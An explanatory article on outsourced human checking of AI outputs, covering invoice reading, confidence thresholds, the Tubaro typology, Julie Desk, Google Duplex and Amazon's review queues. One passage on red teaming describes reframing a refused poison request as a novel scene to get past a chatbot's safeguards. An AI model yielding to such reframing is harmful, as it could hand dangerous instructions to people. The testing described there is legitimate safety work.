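# Outsourced human checking of AI outputs and why it stays hidden

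## Where people enter an AI system

Outsourced human checking is paid work in which people accept, correct or grade the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually for a company they do not deal with directly and often from another country. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) called this work verification in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, a study of online piecework in France. They distinguished it from preparing the data a system learns from and from doing a job that customers think a machine does. A data worker is anyone who earns money by producing, labelling, checking or grading data for AI. A vendor is an outsourcing company or online platform that supplies data workers to an AI company.

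An invoice is a useful example because its path through such a system is short. Suppose a clerk at a building firm photographs a supplier's bill for €1,480. The accounting program can't pay the bill from a photograph. It needs the supplier's name, the date, the total and the bank account as separate text entries. Clerks used to type these in. Software can now read them from the photograph, and people are involved at other points in the process.

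### Teaching software to read

The model that does the reading is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, here a picture, and returns an output, here a list of entries. Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its answers come close to the right ones. Tubaro and colleagues use the example of animal photographs, each tagged "dog" or "other"; after training on enough of them, the model can sort untagged photographs. Training on invoices works the same way, except that the right answer is a whole list.

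People first enter the system by supplying those right answers. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of 6,680 invoices and similar documents. Annotators marked the location of every entry on every page, assigned it one of 55 types and recorded its text. This took about 2,500 hours, including checking, or about 22 minutes a document. For *Chargrid* (2018), an earlier invoice reader, three annotators and a reviewer went through each of 12,000 scanned invoices. *DocReader* (2021) describes a model trained on 1.5 million scanned invoices, but these came only with the values people had extracted, not their locations on the page.

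(The reviewer in the *Chargrid* arrangement was checking other people's labels. No AI output existed yet, so that still counts as preparation, however much it looks like the work that comes later.)

Newer vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can read invoices without special training. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, treats the reading step as largely solved. But it reports that in most financial institutions, the biggest part of the cost of each document is still a person checking what the software read.

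### What comes out, and how sure the software is

The clerk's photograph now goes into the model, and the output is a list of the supplier, date, invoice number and total. Suppose a crease runs through the first digit of the total, and the model returns €7,480.

The entry is a neat number in the right box, so nothing about it looks wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) distinguishes between the photograph, which is the evidence, a person's label, which is a measurement of that evidence, and the model's entry, which is a claim about it. A label can also be wrong, since people misread creased digits too, but people at least expect a measurement to have some error.

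To decide which entries to trust, many systems give each one a confidence between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that it is correct. If these estimates are calibrated, about nine in ten entries with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The company then picks a threshold, accepts entries at or above it, and sends the rest to a person. Raising the threshold normally lowers the error rate among the accepted entries, but it also leaves more entries for people to check.

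All of this depends on a good estimate, and the estimate is often poor. The obvious method is to ask the model how sure it is. Jin and colleagues tried that with two fairly light models on three public collections of invoices and order forms. Given a random correct entry and a random wrong one, the models stated higher confidence in the correct one 55 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model and the documents. Guessing would score 50 percent. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) explains why a model judges its own output poorly. The problem is often in the image, such as a smudge or a confusing layout, and a model that transcribes a smudge fluently has no internal sign that anything went wrong. Asking the model again doesn't help much, since it may read a creased 1 as a 7 every time.

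Jin and colleagues got much further by looking outside the model. Their score combines how legible that part of the page is, whether the value appears where it normally would, and whether it passes simple tests, such as whether net plus tax equals the total and whether a second model reads the same value. The €7,480 would probably fail the arithmetic test. With a target error rate of 10 percent among accepted entries, the models' own signals could clear at most 7 percent of entries without review, while the combined score cleared between 49 and 72 percent. That still leaves 28 to 51 percent for a person to check, and 10 percent is a loose target for anything that moves money; the same team calls a single wrongly approved amount a critical error.

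An AI system's confidence can also be too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a document reader whose confidence on credit card statements averaged 0.781, while audit review put its accuracy at 1.00. The statements were easy to read because they all came from one issuer and looked much alike. A company that relied on that confidence score would pay people to check many entries that needed no fixing.

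### The correction

The doubtful total now appears on a reviewer's screen, ideally next to the photograph with a box around the spot it came from. This is a large part of why annotators record positions, and Šimsa and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't work effectively without them. The reviewer sees the crease, types 1,480 and moves on to the next one.

Tubaro and colleagues interviewed three workers in Africa who did this kind of checking for French clients through IsAHit, a platform based in Paris. Firms that want to digitise their invoices scan them, run software to convert the images to text, and then have people review the results, fill the gaps and correct the mistakes. *Memory-Augmented Agent Training for Business Document Understanding* (2024) describes a similar process at the logistics company Kuehne+Nagel, where a language model extracted tracking numbers and transport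 references from invoices, and workers had to confirm them and explain any discrepancy they found.

The corrected total goes to the accounting program, which pays the supplier. The company may also use the photograph and the corrected total as a training example for the model. Weeks after payment, it may have people grade a sample of invoices. This is too late to prevent a wrong payment, but it shows how often the model errs.

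These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase has several meanings. Figure Eight, a data-labelling company, used it for people who label the rows of data that are difficult for a computer, before there is any finished product. Others use it for the person who approves an output before it takes effect, or for the one who takes over when the software can't complete a task. A customer who reads the phrase in a brochure learns that a person is involved somewhere, but not whether that person sees one invoice in two or one in a thousand, or whether they see it before or after it is paid.

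### Who the checker works for

The building firm in the example probably doesn't know who fixed its invoice. It bought software from an AI company. That company may contract with a vendor, and the vendor may pass the job to a local office or another firm. The person who fixed the invoice works for whichever of these is last in the chain.

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes one such chain in unusual detail. In the summer of 2022, one of the researchers spent 160 hours observing work at two centres in India, both affiliated with a vendor given the pseudonym Data Futures. The vendor's headquarters in Bangalore won projects from AI companies in India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and passed them to six centres in smaller cities and towns. Each centre was an ordinary office with a hierarchy of entry-level annotators, senior annotators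 who checked their work, team leads, and managers who dealt with the client.

One team there supported shops without tills, where cameras and software work out what each shopper has taken and bill them automatically. When the software made a mistake, someone in India checked the shopping cart and corrected it in nearly real time. The client contracted for a fixed number of people around the clock and specified each week how many it wanted in each of three shifts. On a sample Monday, it wanted 31 in the morning, 17 in the middle of the day and 37 at night. The night shift was the largest because night in India overlaps with busy shopping hours in North America. In the other common type of contract, the client pays for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and leaves the staffing to the vendor.

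A platform is a website where clients post small tasks and workers take them up from their own computer or phone. They are paid by the task and have no office or shifts. Tubaro and colleagues stress that the platform legally treats client and worker as two independent businesses making a one-off deal, and that it spreads a job over many anonymous people, any of whom it can replace. Someone checking invoices in an office may see the same client's paperwork for months and have a team lead to ask about an odd invoice. On a platform, they may see a single page and never learn whose it was or what the answer was for.

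Many vendors combine both models. The German company Clickworker runs an open marketplace and also manages whole projects for larger clients. Work can also pass through more than one company before it reaches a worker. One maker of voice-assistant software told Tubaro and colleagues that when its customers order custom recordings, it passes the order to a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or its French counterpart, Foule Factory, and monitors the result.

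Some AI companies employ reviewers abroad directly instead of using a vendor. In the broad sense, "outsourced" covers these offshore employees as well as contractors, because the effect on the customer is much the same. In both cases, someone far away has handled the invoice, and nothing in the product shows it.

Outsiders have trouble tracing even the main links in these chains. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes how Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate there, tried to map them using existing databases, news reports and her own records of where vendors have their delivery centres. Her map links 13 data-labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and to sites in 31 countries. Ma says it is far from complete, and she thinks companies keep the chain opaque to avoid accountability.

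### People as a software component

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, made this way of working familiar. Amazon first built it to remove duplicates from its own product catalogue. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both at Amazon Web Services, explained the idea in ACM Queue in 2006. Programmers were used to writing programs that send a request to another computer and get an answer back. Mechanical Turk let a program send a request to a person in the same way. The program posted a small task with a price on it, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" Someone on the website answered it, the program collected the answer, and the worker was paid once the customer approved it. A careful customer could ask five people and accept an answer as soon as three agreed.

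Barr and Cabrera wrote that, from the program's side, the exchange "looks very much like any remote procedure call", meaning a request for another computer to run something. In 2026, Amazon Mechanical Turk's website still advertised "Human intelligence through an API" (an API is the set of commands through which one program uses another). Some of the earliest tasks were close to verification. For a business directory with street photographs, Amazon's software picked several candidate pictures for each address, and a person chose the best.

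Amazon Mechanical Turk takes its name from a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, a wooden figure in Ottoman dress that beat many opponents because a chess master was hiding inside. Amazon was open about the reference. Barr and Cabrera wrote that its service puts up a mechanical front "to conceal, or abstract, the human processing power" within. Engineers use "abstract" neutrally to mean sparing a tool's users the details of how it works, which in this case meant hiding the person doing the work. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, is more critical. It reports that the platform showed workers to customers as numbers without names, and interprets this as a deliberate way of making their labour invisible.

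In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September. Kauffman, who once worked on the site full-time, argues in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that demand for the kind of work it offered has outlived the platform. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) makes a similar point about training data and names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people for it.

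The clerk at the building firm sees a total of €1,480 and has no reason to think about it further. Three questions remain about the person who corrected it: what such checkers do across the many products that use them, why customers and regulators so seldom see them, and what research has found about the checkers and the reliability of their work.

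## What counts as verification

The person who fixed the creased total was doing what Tubaro and colleagues call verification, a category they had not planned to include. When they began their fieldwork in France in 2017, they expected paid workers to do only preparation, because in theory machine learning needs people just to supply and label the data.

### How the category came about

The study ran through 2017 and 2018. The team compiled an inventory of platforms and vendors from websites, press kits and industry reports, and interviewed three French clients and platform owners. They posted a questionnaire of about 25 minutes as a paid task on Foule Factory and collected 908 complete responses. The 2020 paper uses one open question from it, which asked people to describe their last task. The team invited 72 of the respondents to a longer interview. They also interviewed 14 French workers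 active on international platforms such as Appen and Lionbridge, and the three African workers on IsAHit.

They wanted all of these views because each is partial. Company staff know what the technology needs but are often unwilling or unable to discuss the people behind it. Platforms know the market but have clients to attract. Workers know the task but often don't know its purpose. One worker, a 25-year-old called D. in the paper, had been drawing circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads and could not work out why anyone would want this done.

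The questionnaires mostly confirmed the original expectation. People had recorded themselves asking about the weather, matched product photographs and removed identifying details from CVs. The surprises came from interviews. K., who had founded a start-up in Paris, complained that his competitors sold AI while sending all the work to people overseas, and called Madagascar "the leader in French artificial intelligence". S., a student, had interned at a company that sold luxury travel advice, supposedly from a recommendation algorithm, but did no machine learning. Accounts like these led the team to add impersonation to their scheme, and what workers told them then led them to add verification.

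The fullest of those accounts came from J., interviewed in 2018. She had spent six months improving the French version of a voice assistant sold by a large technology multinational. She listened to recordings of users, mostly between 3 and 15 seconds long, and compared them with the software's transcripts. When a transcript had a wrong word or verb ending, she marked and corrected it. She also tagged any noises or events that might explain why the software had recognized one sentence and not another. Colleagues did the same job in other European languages, under the same guidelines. The company had not told users about this work, and J. complained loudly about the invasion of their privacy.

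Tubaro and colleagues define verification as a person checking a trained model's output for accuracy and correcting it if necessary. They call this kind of work "post-robot". J.'s work didn't fit the categories the team already had. It was secret, like impersonation, but she wasn't standing in for software that couldn't do the job, since the assistant was on the market and working. Like preparation, her corrections would help engineers prevent the same mistakes in future, but she made them by amending the output of a model that engineers had already trained.

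The category rests on few cases: J., a worker called A. who rated search results, the three invoice checkers, and a blog post by a start-up. These are enough to show that such work exists and differs from labelling, but not how common it is, and the paper gives no count. J.'s account gained support in 2019, when news reports revealed that paid workers were listening to people's conversations with smart assistants.

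### Applying the definition

Three questions make the definition easier to apply:

- Had a trained model already produced an output when the person came in?
- Did the person judge that output, or supply a new one?
- Did the user's result wait for the person?

If the AI had not yet produced an output, the person may have been preparing data or doing the whole job by hand. If it had, but the person replaced the output, the work is closer to impersonation. Verification takes two forms, depending on when the person checks the output. In a live check, the person acts before the output takes effect, or in time to change its effect. In after-the-fact grading, the user already has the output, and the company uses the person's judgement to measure or retrain the system.

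The invoice correction is clearly a live check, because a person corrects the model's figure of €7,480 before the payment goes out. But the IsAHit workers also filled gaps that the software had left. Someone who types a date into an empty box has no output to judge, so for that entry they are doing the same work that data entry clerks did before the software existed.

A.'s ratings are after-the-fact grading. She assessed how relevant a search engine's or chat program's output was to a user's request. She didn't write a better answer, and a rating normally comes too late to help the person who asked. A. had also spent several weeks, 30 hours a week, checking terrorist videos after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. This work also required judgement, but no model had made the videos, and Tubaro and colleagues class it as preparation because such decisions train later filters. If a trained filter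 had flagged a video and A. had reviewed the flag, she would have been verifying the filter's output.

Labelling firms are an awkward case. Some of their tools draw rough outlines around the cars in a street photograph, and a worker adjusts them. The worker is verifying the labelling tool, since a trained model produced the outlines and a person corrects them. But no driver relies on those outlines. They become training data for another model, perhaps one that will steer a car, so the worker is also helping to prepare that model. Whether the work counts as verification therefore depends on which system the questions refer to. For a customer, that is the system whose output they receive.

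Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. A customer copied "Julie" into a conversation, and the service proposed times to everyone and sent the invitations. At first, no software did this. Julien Hobeika, one of the founders, writes in Julie Desk's *How to build Empathy in AI?* that they answered every request by hand for eight months to learn how scheduling works. Julie Desk (2016) gives the period as six months. Tubaro and colleagues count this period as impersonation.

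Once the founders had built the software, it processed each request first, and an operator then approved every reply before it went out. This was a live check with a 100 percent review rate. Hobeika said the machine did 80 percent correctly and people corrected the other 20 percent. Customers had to wait for the operator, and in a help page titled *Why would I need Julie?*, Julie Desk promised a reply within two hours and gave the average as 20 minutes. The company also told customers on that page that a human operator supervised the assistant. Since this open checking and J.'s hidden work are both verification, secrecy can't be part of the definition.

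(Hobeika tells a story that suggests another use for a human checker. After a mistake, a customer asked the company to fix the "bug". It told him that an operator had missed the error and explained the operator's reasoning, and he said he completely understood. Hobeika concluded that people forgive a person more readily than a machine.)

Google Duplex, which uses an artificial voice to phone restaurants and book tables, gives a different result. Tubaro and colleagues describe it as an algorithm that hands over to a person when it can't finish, and report that people made up to a quarter of the calls. Their source, The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), cites Google as saying that about 25 percent of calls started with a person, and that a person stepped in during about 15 percent of those that started with the machine. Out of 100 calls, then, people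 started about 25 and joined about 11 more partway through, leaving about 64 to the software alone.

The 25 calls contained no machine conversation to judge. Google said it had a person call when, for example, it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer. One such caller, a man with an Irish accent, phoned a restaurant in Albany, California, under the caller ID "Google Assistant". When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said no. In the other 11 calls, the software produced part of the conversation, but the person who took over had to supply words of their own. Both kinds of call are impersonation under Tubaro and colleagues' definition. Listening to the recordings later and marking the software's mistakes would have been verification.

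The newspaper also ran its own test, in which people handled three of four successful bookings, and concluded that humans still largely operated Duplex. Four calls are too few to support that conclusion, because even if Google's 25 percent figure is right, people would handle at least three of four by chance about one time in twenty. Two of the calls also went to the same restaurant, where the same doubt about reservations may have applied both times.

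### When checking becomes doing the job

Julie Desk and Duplex differ in how much of the work people did, but no percentage of human work marks the line between verification and impersonation. In a thought experiment that shows why, software still drafts each Julie Desk reply and an operator still approves it, and only the share of replies that operators change varies.

If operators change 1 percent of the software's replies, they are proofreaders. At 20 percent, the arrangement is roughly the one Hobeika described. At 60 percent, a customer might start to question what the software contributes, and at 100 percent no reply goes out as the software wrote it. Whether that last case is impersonation depends on what the operators change. If the software always finds the right time and place but addresses people too formally, the operators may change only one word in every reply, and the software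 still does nearly all the work. If the drafts are useless and the operators delete each one and write their own, the share is also 100 percent, but the operators are running a scheduling service by hand.

If operators approve 99 replies unchanged and write the hundredth from scratch, a person has still done the whole job for that one customer, however good the average looks. The label "verification" therefore applies to individual outputs, because the same product can contain some that a person only checked and others that a person wrote.

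A better test is to imagine that the operator never saw the draft. If the operator would then have more work to do, or would send a different reply, the draft was contributing something and the operator was checking it. Otherwise, the operator was doing the job. Losing the drafts would slow down every reply in the example with the overly formal software, but it would save time in the one with the useless drafts, because the operators would no longer have to delete them.

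This test leaves some cases unclear, such as an operator who keeps the proposed date and rewrites everything else. Tubaro and colleagues write that the boundary between verification and impersonation becomes "fuzzy" when people correct errors in real time, and that many real cases lie somewhere between their types. They give Julie Desk's operators as an example of both. The shops without tills that workers in India monitor are just as hard to classify, because a worker might remove one wrongly billed yoghurt or reconstruct the whole basket from the video. Tubaro and colleagues also note that either verification or impersonation can produce data for later training, so the same correction may count as preparation as well.

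In ordinary use, a person impersonates a machine by doing a task that someone has presented as the machine's. If Julie Desk had told customers that people wrote every reply, it would have been selling a secretarial service, and nobody would have been impersonating a machine. Tubaro and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean that a person replaces some or all of the algorithm. They apply it even to Amazon Mechanical Turk, although Amazon was always open about the people involved.

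The share of outputs that people change indicates how good the software is, provided it is clear what the number counts. It is easily confused with the review rate, the share that people read. Julie Desk's operators changed about 20 percent but read everything, and the company had to pay for the reading. The 20 percent, which Hobeika calls a "work ratio", may also count steps rather than replies, since the company's software broke each request into steps such as who, what, when and where. If a fifth of the steps were wrong, each reply took four steps and the errors were independent, operators would have had to correct about 59 percent of replies.

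### Ghost work, heteromation and pseudo-automation

Other researchers have drawn the lines elsewhere. The best-known alternative term is ghost work, from Microsoft researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) uses it for human labour that supports many apps, websites and AI systems but is hard for outsiders to see. Gray told the journalist Karen Hao that such labour arguably becomes ghost work "when the proposition is that there are no humans involved", so the term depends on how a company sells its product. J. was doing ghost work. Julie Desk's operators had a similar job, but it probably wasn't ghost work because the company told customers about them.

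Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, object that the term "ghost work" covers too much, including translation, customer chat and social media moderation. In the case of the building firm with the creased invoice, the term would tell us that a hidden person was involved, but not whether that person had labelled invoices years ago or read this one before it was paid.

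Gray and Suri's other idea, the paradox of automation's last mile, is that as machines learn to do one task, new tasks appear just beyond their abilities, and temporary labour markets form around those tasks and later disappear. Gray described it in *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), a post on the blog of her research group, the Social Media Collective, and she and Suri returned to it in *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* (2017). Invoices fit this pattern well, since software took over the typing and created the job of checking what it had typed. But last-mile work can also be labelling or phoning a restaurant, so the idea describes where the work comes from without distinguishing one kind from another.

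Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, define heteromation as labour that supports technological systems and businesses and that people do for little or no money. Their examples include scanning one's own groceries, writing online reviews and working on Mechanical Turk, which they say pays about $2 an hour. Because the definition depends on pay, it includes a diner who reviews a restaurant for free, even if no AI is involved, but excludes a well-paid invoice checker. The concept is more useful for asking who profits than for deciding what counts as verification. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, apply it to the low-paid people who moderate content, label data and check facts for AI systems.

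*Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) applies its title term to self-service machines, which shift work to the customer. The researchers interviewed 22 current and former cashiers about self-checkout. There, the shopper scans the groceries unpaid, and no trained model has to produce anything for a person to judge. The shopper also isn't impersonating a machine, since it is obvious who is scanning.

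The cashier who supervises the machines comes closer to verification. Some self-checkouts use cameras to compare what a shopper scans with what goes into the bag. An employee who looks into a mismatch is checking an AI system's output in front of the shopper it affects. The cashiers described having to watch and police several customers at once, and some blamed the machine to avoid conflict. An invoice checker in another country never meets the customer, who has nobody to argue with. Outsiders may then have only the company's account of the work. Moradi and colleagues mention one such case, in which Amazon denied a report that people in India had manually reviewed about 70 percent of transactions in 2022 at shops using its Just Walk Out system.

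Muldoon and colleagues' scheme is the closest alternative to the 2020 typology. It is based on their 2023 visits to three offices of the vendor Sama in Kenya and Uganda, where they observed the work and interviewed 46 workers and managers. They divide the checking that follows training into two activities. Model evaluation scores a model as a whole, for example against a set of tasks with known answers. Data verification reviews and corrects either individual predictions or the labels in the training data.

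Muldoon and colleagues say that what Tubaro and colleagues call verification is model evaluation. That fits A.'s ratings reasonably well, but J. and the invoice checkers corrected one output at a time, which would be data verification by Muldoon and colleagues' own definitions. That category is also flawed, because it groups people who correct live predictions with people who correct labels before training. The difference matters to the building firm because a corrected prediction stops €7,480 from leaving its account, while a corrected label may improve some future model.

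### Adversarial testing of chatbots

The definition has also loosened since 2020. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, still describes verification as checking the accuracy of outputs, but her example is red teaming, in which workers try to get a generative AI system to produce something harmful. A tester might ask a chatbot for instructions for making a poison, rephrase the request as a scene in a novel when it refuses, and record the responses.

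Red teaming partly counts as verification. The chatbot is a trained model, it has produced an answer, and the tester judges that answer. No user is waiting for it, because the tester asked the question. But accuracy is the wrong standard, since an accurate recipe for poison is worse than a muddled one. The tester also has to invent the question, and much of the skill lies in thinking of requests that will get past the model's safeguards. J., by contrast, received recordings of things people had really said. If the company later trains the model on the tester's requests, writing them was preparation, because it produced training data.

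The timing also differs. In the 2020 cases, people came in after a company had trained, tested and marketed its product. Tubaro now places verification at inference, which is whenever a trained model is producing outputs and can include tests before release. The broad definition covers any check on a trained system's output, so judging the chatbot's answers is verification, while inventing the attacks is a separate job done by the same person.

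Her description of impersonation has widened too, and now covers people who "manually accompany, and sometimes replace" algorithms in unusual situations. An operator who reads an odd scheduling request and approves the software's reply is arguably accompanying the algorithm, so the overlap that Tubaro and colleagues admitted in 2020 has grown. The wider use of "verification" also makes headcounts harder to interpret. A vendor with 500 people in verification might employ them to read customers' invoices before payment, or to attack unreleased chatbots without ever seeing a customer's data.

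## Checking uncertain outputs before they take effect

Julie Desk's operators read every reply before it went out. Checking every reply is easy to organise, but the cost rises with each new customer. It is cheaper for people to check only the outputs that the software rates as uncertain and to release the rest at once.

### From the software to a reviewer and back

Suppose a warehouse camera films someone putting a box of toothbrushes into a shelving unit. The software identifies the compartment as C4, with a confidence of 0.83. The company has set its confidence threshold at 0.95, so the software puts the clip in a review queue instead of entering the location in the stock records. The next free reviewer watches the clip, sees that the box went into C5 and clicks on that compartment. The software records C5 and saves the clip with the reviewer's answer, which engineers can later use as a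 training example.

How long the clip can wait for a check depends on when the result is needed. A check on where toothbrushes are stored can wait until a customer orders some. A shop without tills needs the result before it sends the receipt. A driverless car that has stopped in traffic and asked for remote assistance (advice from a person elsewhere) may need an answer within seconds.

Queues become slow well before reviewers are fully busy. A reviewer who takes ten seconds per clip on average can handle 360 an hour. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where clips arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(360 − a) hours, where a is the number of clips arriving each hour. That is 20 seconds at 180 clips an hour, 100 seconds at 324, and 200 seconds at 342, even though the reviewer is still idle 5 percent of the time at that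 rate. At 360, the queue grows without limit.

A company that promises quick results therefore has to pay for some idle time, bring in more people for busy hours, or press reviewers to work faster. It can also lower the confidence threshold when the queue gets long and send out more doubtful answers unchecked. Customers wouldn't be able to tell, because an unchecked receipt looks the same as a checked one.

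The stored corrections come only from cases the software was unsure about, so a mistake it made with a confidence of 0.99 never reaches a reviewer or becomes a training example. To find such mistakes, the company also has to send reviewers a random sample of the confident outputs.

### When a check is worth its cost

A company that wants to keep its total costs down can work out where to set the threshold with a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a particular model output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output takes effect, c the cost of a check, and q the chance that the output is wrong after a person has checked it.

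If the company releases the output unchecked, its expected loss is p × L. If it pays for a check, it spends c and still expects to lose q × L. The check is worthwhile when

p × L > c + q × L

which is the same as

(p − q) × L > c

The left side is the expected saving from the errors the check removes. Dividing by L gives a threshold of q + c/L, and the company should send an output to a person when p is above it.

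Suppose, using invented figures, that a mistake costs $5, a check costs 3 cents, and 2 percent of outputs are wrong after a check. The cost of a check divided by the cost of a mistake, c/L, is then 0.6 percent, and adding 2 percent gives a threshold of 2.6 percent. If the software's confidence is well calibrated, a person should check every output with confidence below 0.974. An output with a 5 percent chance of error has an expected cost of 25 cents if the company releases it unchecked and 13 cents if it pays for a check. With a 1 percent chance of error, the expected costs are 5 cents unchecked and 13 cents checked. Even a free check would make this second output worse on average, because the reviewer is wrong more often than the software.

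Most of the 2.6 percent threshold comes from the reviewers' mistakes rather than the cost of review, so it would fall only to 2.0006 percent if a mistake cost $5,000 instead of $5. A company in that position gains little by sending more outputs to the same reviewers. It needs more accurate checks, perhaps from two people who answer separately.

For small sums, the cost of the check matters much more. If a mistake costs 50 cents, the threshold rises to 8 percent. If a mistake costs 3 cents or less, a check costs more than it saves, even when the output is certain to be wrong.

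So a company shouldn't sort its queue by confidence alone. Suppose that misreading an invoice would lose its full amount, and q is still 2 percent. Checking a €1,480 invoice with a 3 percent chance of error saves an expected €14.80, while checking a €12 invoice with a 20 percent chance of error saves €2.16. If there is time for only one, the reviewer should get the larger invoice, even though its confidence score is much higher.

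The rule requires a reliable value for p, which software often can't supply, as Jin and colleagues found with invoices. It also simplifies by treating q as a single number. A blurred clip that confuses the software may also confuse the reviewer, so q is probably higher for queued cases than for a random sample.

### Amazon's warehouse cameras

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, describes a very large queue of this kind in *The eyes of Amazon* (2022). It interviewed 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of whom had reviewed video in India or Costa Rica while employed directly by Amazon rather than by a vendor.

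In these warehouses, robots bring shelving units to workers called stowers, who put products on them. Under a system known inside Amazon as Nike, cameras at each station record where the products go, largely replacing handheld scanners. Amazon was introducing it at its warehouse in Bolton, in north-west England, in the summer of 2020. Stowers there had instructions to stay in view of the cameras and use "clean and straight movements" to help the software follow them. When the software still couldn't follow them, the footage went to a reviewer abroad, who decided whether the product was safely on the shelf and marked where it was. This is a live check if the reviewer's answer reaches the stock records before anyone goes to fetch the product.

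Amazon said the software was 95 percent accurate, and according to the Bureau, the remaining cases needed manual checks. But accuracy is different from the share of cases that don't need checking. Software that is wrong 5 percent of the time can't identify exactly which answers are wrong, so people would have to check many correct answers to catch all the errors. The figure makes more sense as the share of cases the software settled without help.

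On that reading, one million stowed items lead to 50,000 checks. A former reviewer in India gave the Bureau a document that ranks 25 employees by "takt" time, the average number of seconds each one spent on a video. The fastest took 5.7 seconds and the slowest 13. At those speeds, 50,000 checks take between about 79 and 181 hours. One reviewer described watching videos for seven and a half hours a day. At that rate, the checks for a million items would take between 11 and 24 people one day.

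Each item took very little labour, but the Bureau reports that reviewers received millions of images and videos every day. At those speeds, reviewing each million would take roughly 210 to 480 people.

The article also says that reviewers checked up to 8,000 videos a day, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking. Checking 8,000 videos in seven and a half hours would leave 3.4 seconds for each, and the fastest person on the list could have checked only about 4,700 in that time. Shifts could run to 11 hours before Christmas, but even 11 hours without a break would leave less than five seconds per video. The clips lasted from two seconds to two minutes, so the 8,000 figure probably comes from a team that had very short ones. Because it is a maximum, the takt times are a better guide to an ordinary day.

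The Indian reviewers the Bureau interviewed earned an average of 25,000 rupees (£265) a month, and the Costa Ricans 514,000 colones (£716). The lowest pay it reports is £212. Assuming 22 working days a month, the Indian average comes to about a quarter of a penny per video for the fastest person in the ranking and just under 0.6 of a penny for the slowest. Amazon also pays for offices, managers and software, so the full cost of a check is higher.

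Lower wages make more outputs worth checking. Suppose a misplaced product wastes 50 pence of somebody's time. If a check costs a quarter of a penny, it is worthwhile when the output's chance of being wrong is more than half a percentage point above the reviewers' own error rate. If a check costs ten times as much, the gap must be more than five points. A company with access to cheap labour therefore has a reason to have people check more outputs, including many that a company paying higher wages would release unchecked.

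Managers required between 95 and 99.5 percent accuracy. One woman in Bengaluru, whom the Bureau calls Nitara, failed her probation because she missed her target. A timer on the screen counted the seconds spent on each video, and reviewers who took too long could be retrained, disciplined or dismissed. The takt ranking showed the bottom four names in red. Reviewers said they could hardly blink, and some reported headaches, eye pain and worsening eyesight.

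So much pressure to be quick may not even be good for the company. In the illustration where a mistake costs $5, one extra percentage point of reviewer error costs an average of 5 cents per check. The check itself costs 3 cents, so working twice as fast would save at most 1.5 cents.

Like the stowing system, Amazon's system for monitoring the distance between workers sent doubtful cases abroad. During the pandemic, screens in its US warehouses showed workers with a six-foot green circle around their feet, which turned red if they came too close to a colleague. When the software was unsure of the distance, it sent the image to a reviewer. Thiago, who did this work in Costa Rica, said he got a new image every six seconds or less. The warehouse worker had presumably seen a red or green circle by then, so the reviewer could only correct the record.

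Steve Kelly, a spokesman for Amazon, accused the reporters of using "a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture". He said the reviewers' software encouraged them to take short breaks, and Amazon said they could use the bathroom as needed. Two former reviewers said they could raise an issue when they saw a stower break Amazon's rules, but Kelly said Nike cameras were only for inventory and that Amazon didn't use information from the system to coach people about such violations.

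The 21 people's accounts are good evidence that some teams worked under these conditions. Amazon is right that so few people can't represent a workforce that handled millions of clips a day, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. Even without these accounts, Amazon's own statements show that the queue existed, since the company supplied the accuracy figure and answered questions about the reviewers' breaks. The takt ranking is a company document, although it covers only one group of 25.

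One of the nine stowers the Bureau interviewed knew that footage from their station could go to another country for review. All these figures are from 2022 or earlier. The reviewers' answers also trained the software, so a smaller share of cases may need a person now.

### Just Walk Out

Some of the reviewers in India worked on footage from Amazon Go, a chain of shops without checkouts that used the Just Walk Out system. A shopper scans a payment method at the entrance, picks up items while cameras and weight sensors track what is taken, and leaves. The receipt comes later by email, which leaves time for someone to check a doubtful basket before the customer sees a total.

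The best-known figure about the system is also the most garbled. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it in a careful form. Citing earlier reporting by The Information, a technology news site, it says that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. The target was between 20 and 50. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.)

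Other accounts turned this into a claim that people had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales, or 70 percent of transactions, which is the version Moradi and colleagues mention. But one sale can need several reviews. A shopper with a full basket may confuse the cameras several times, while someone who buys a bottle of water does not confuse them. If 100 large baskets needed seven reviews each and the other 900 sales needed none, there would be 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but people would have looked at only 10 percent of the sales. If reviews fell on sales at random, about half of the sales would get at least one. The share reaches 70 percent only if no sale needed a second review.

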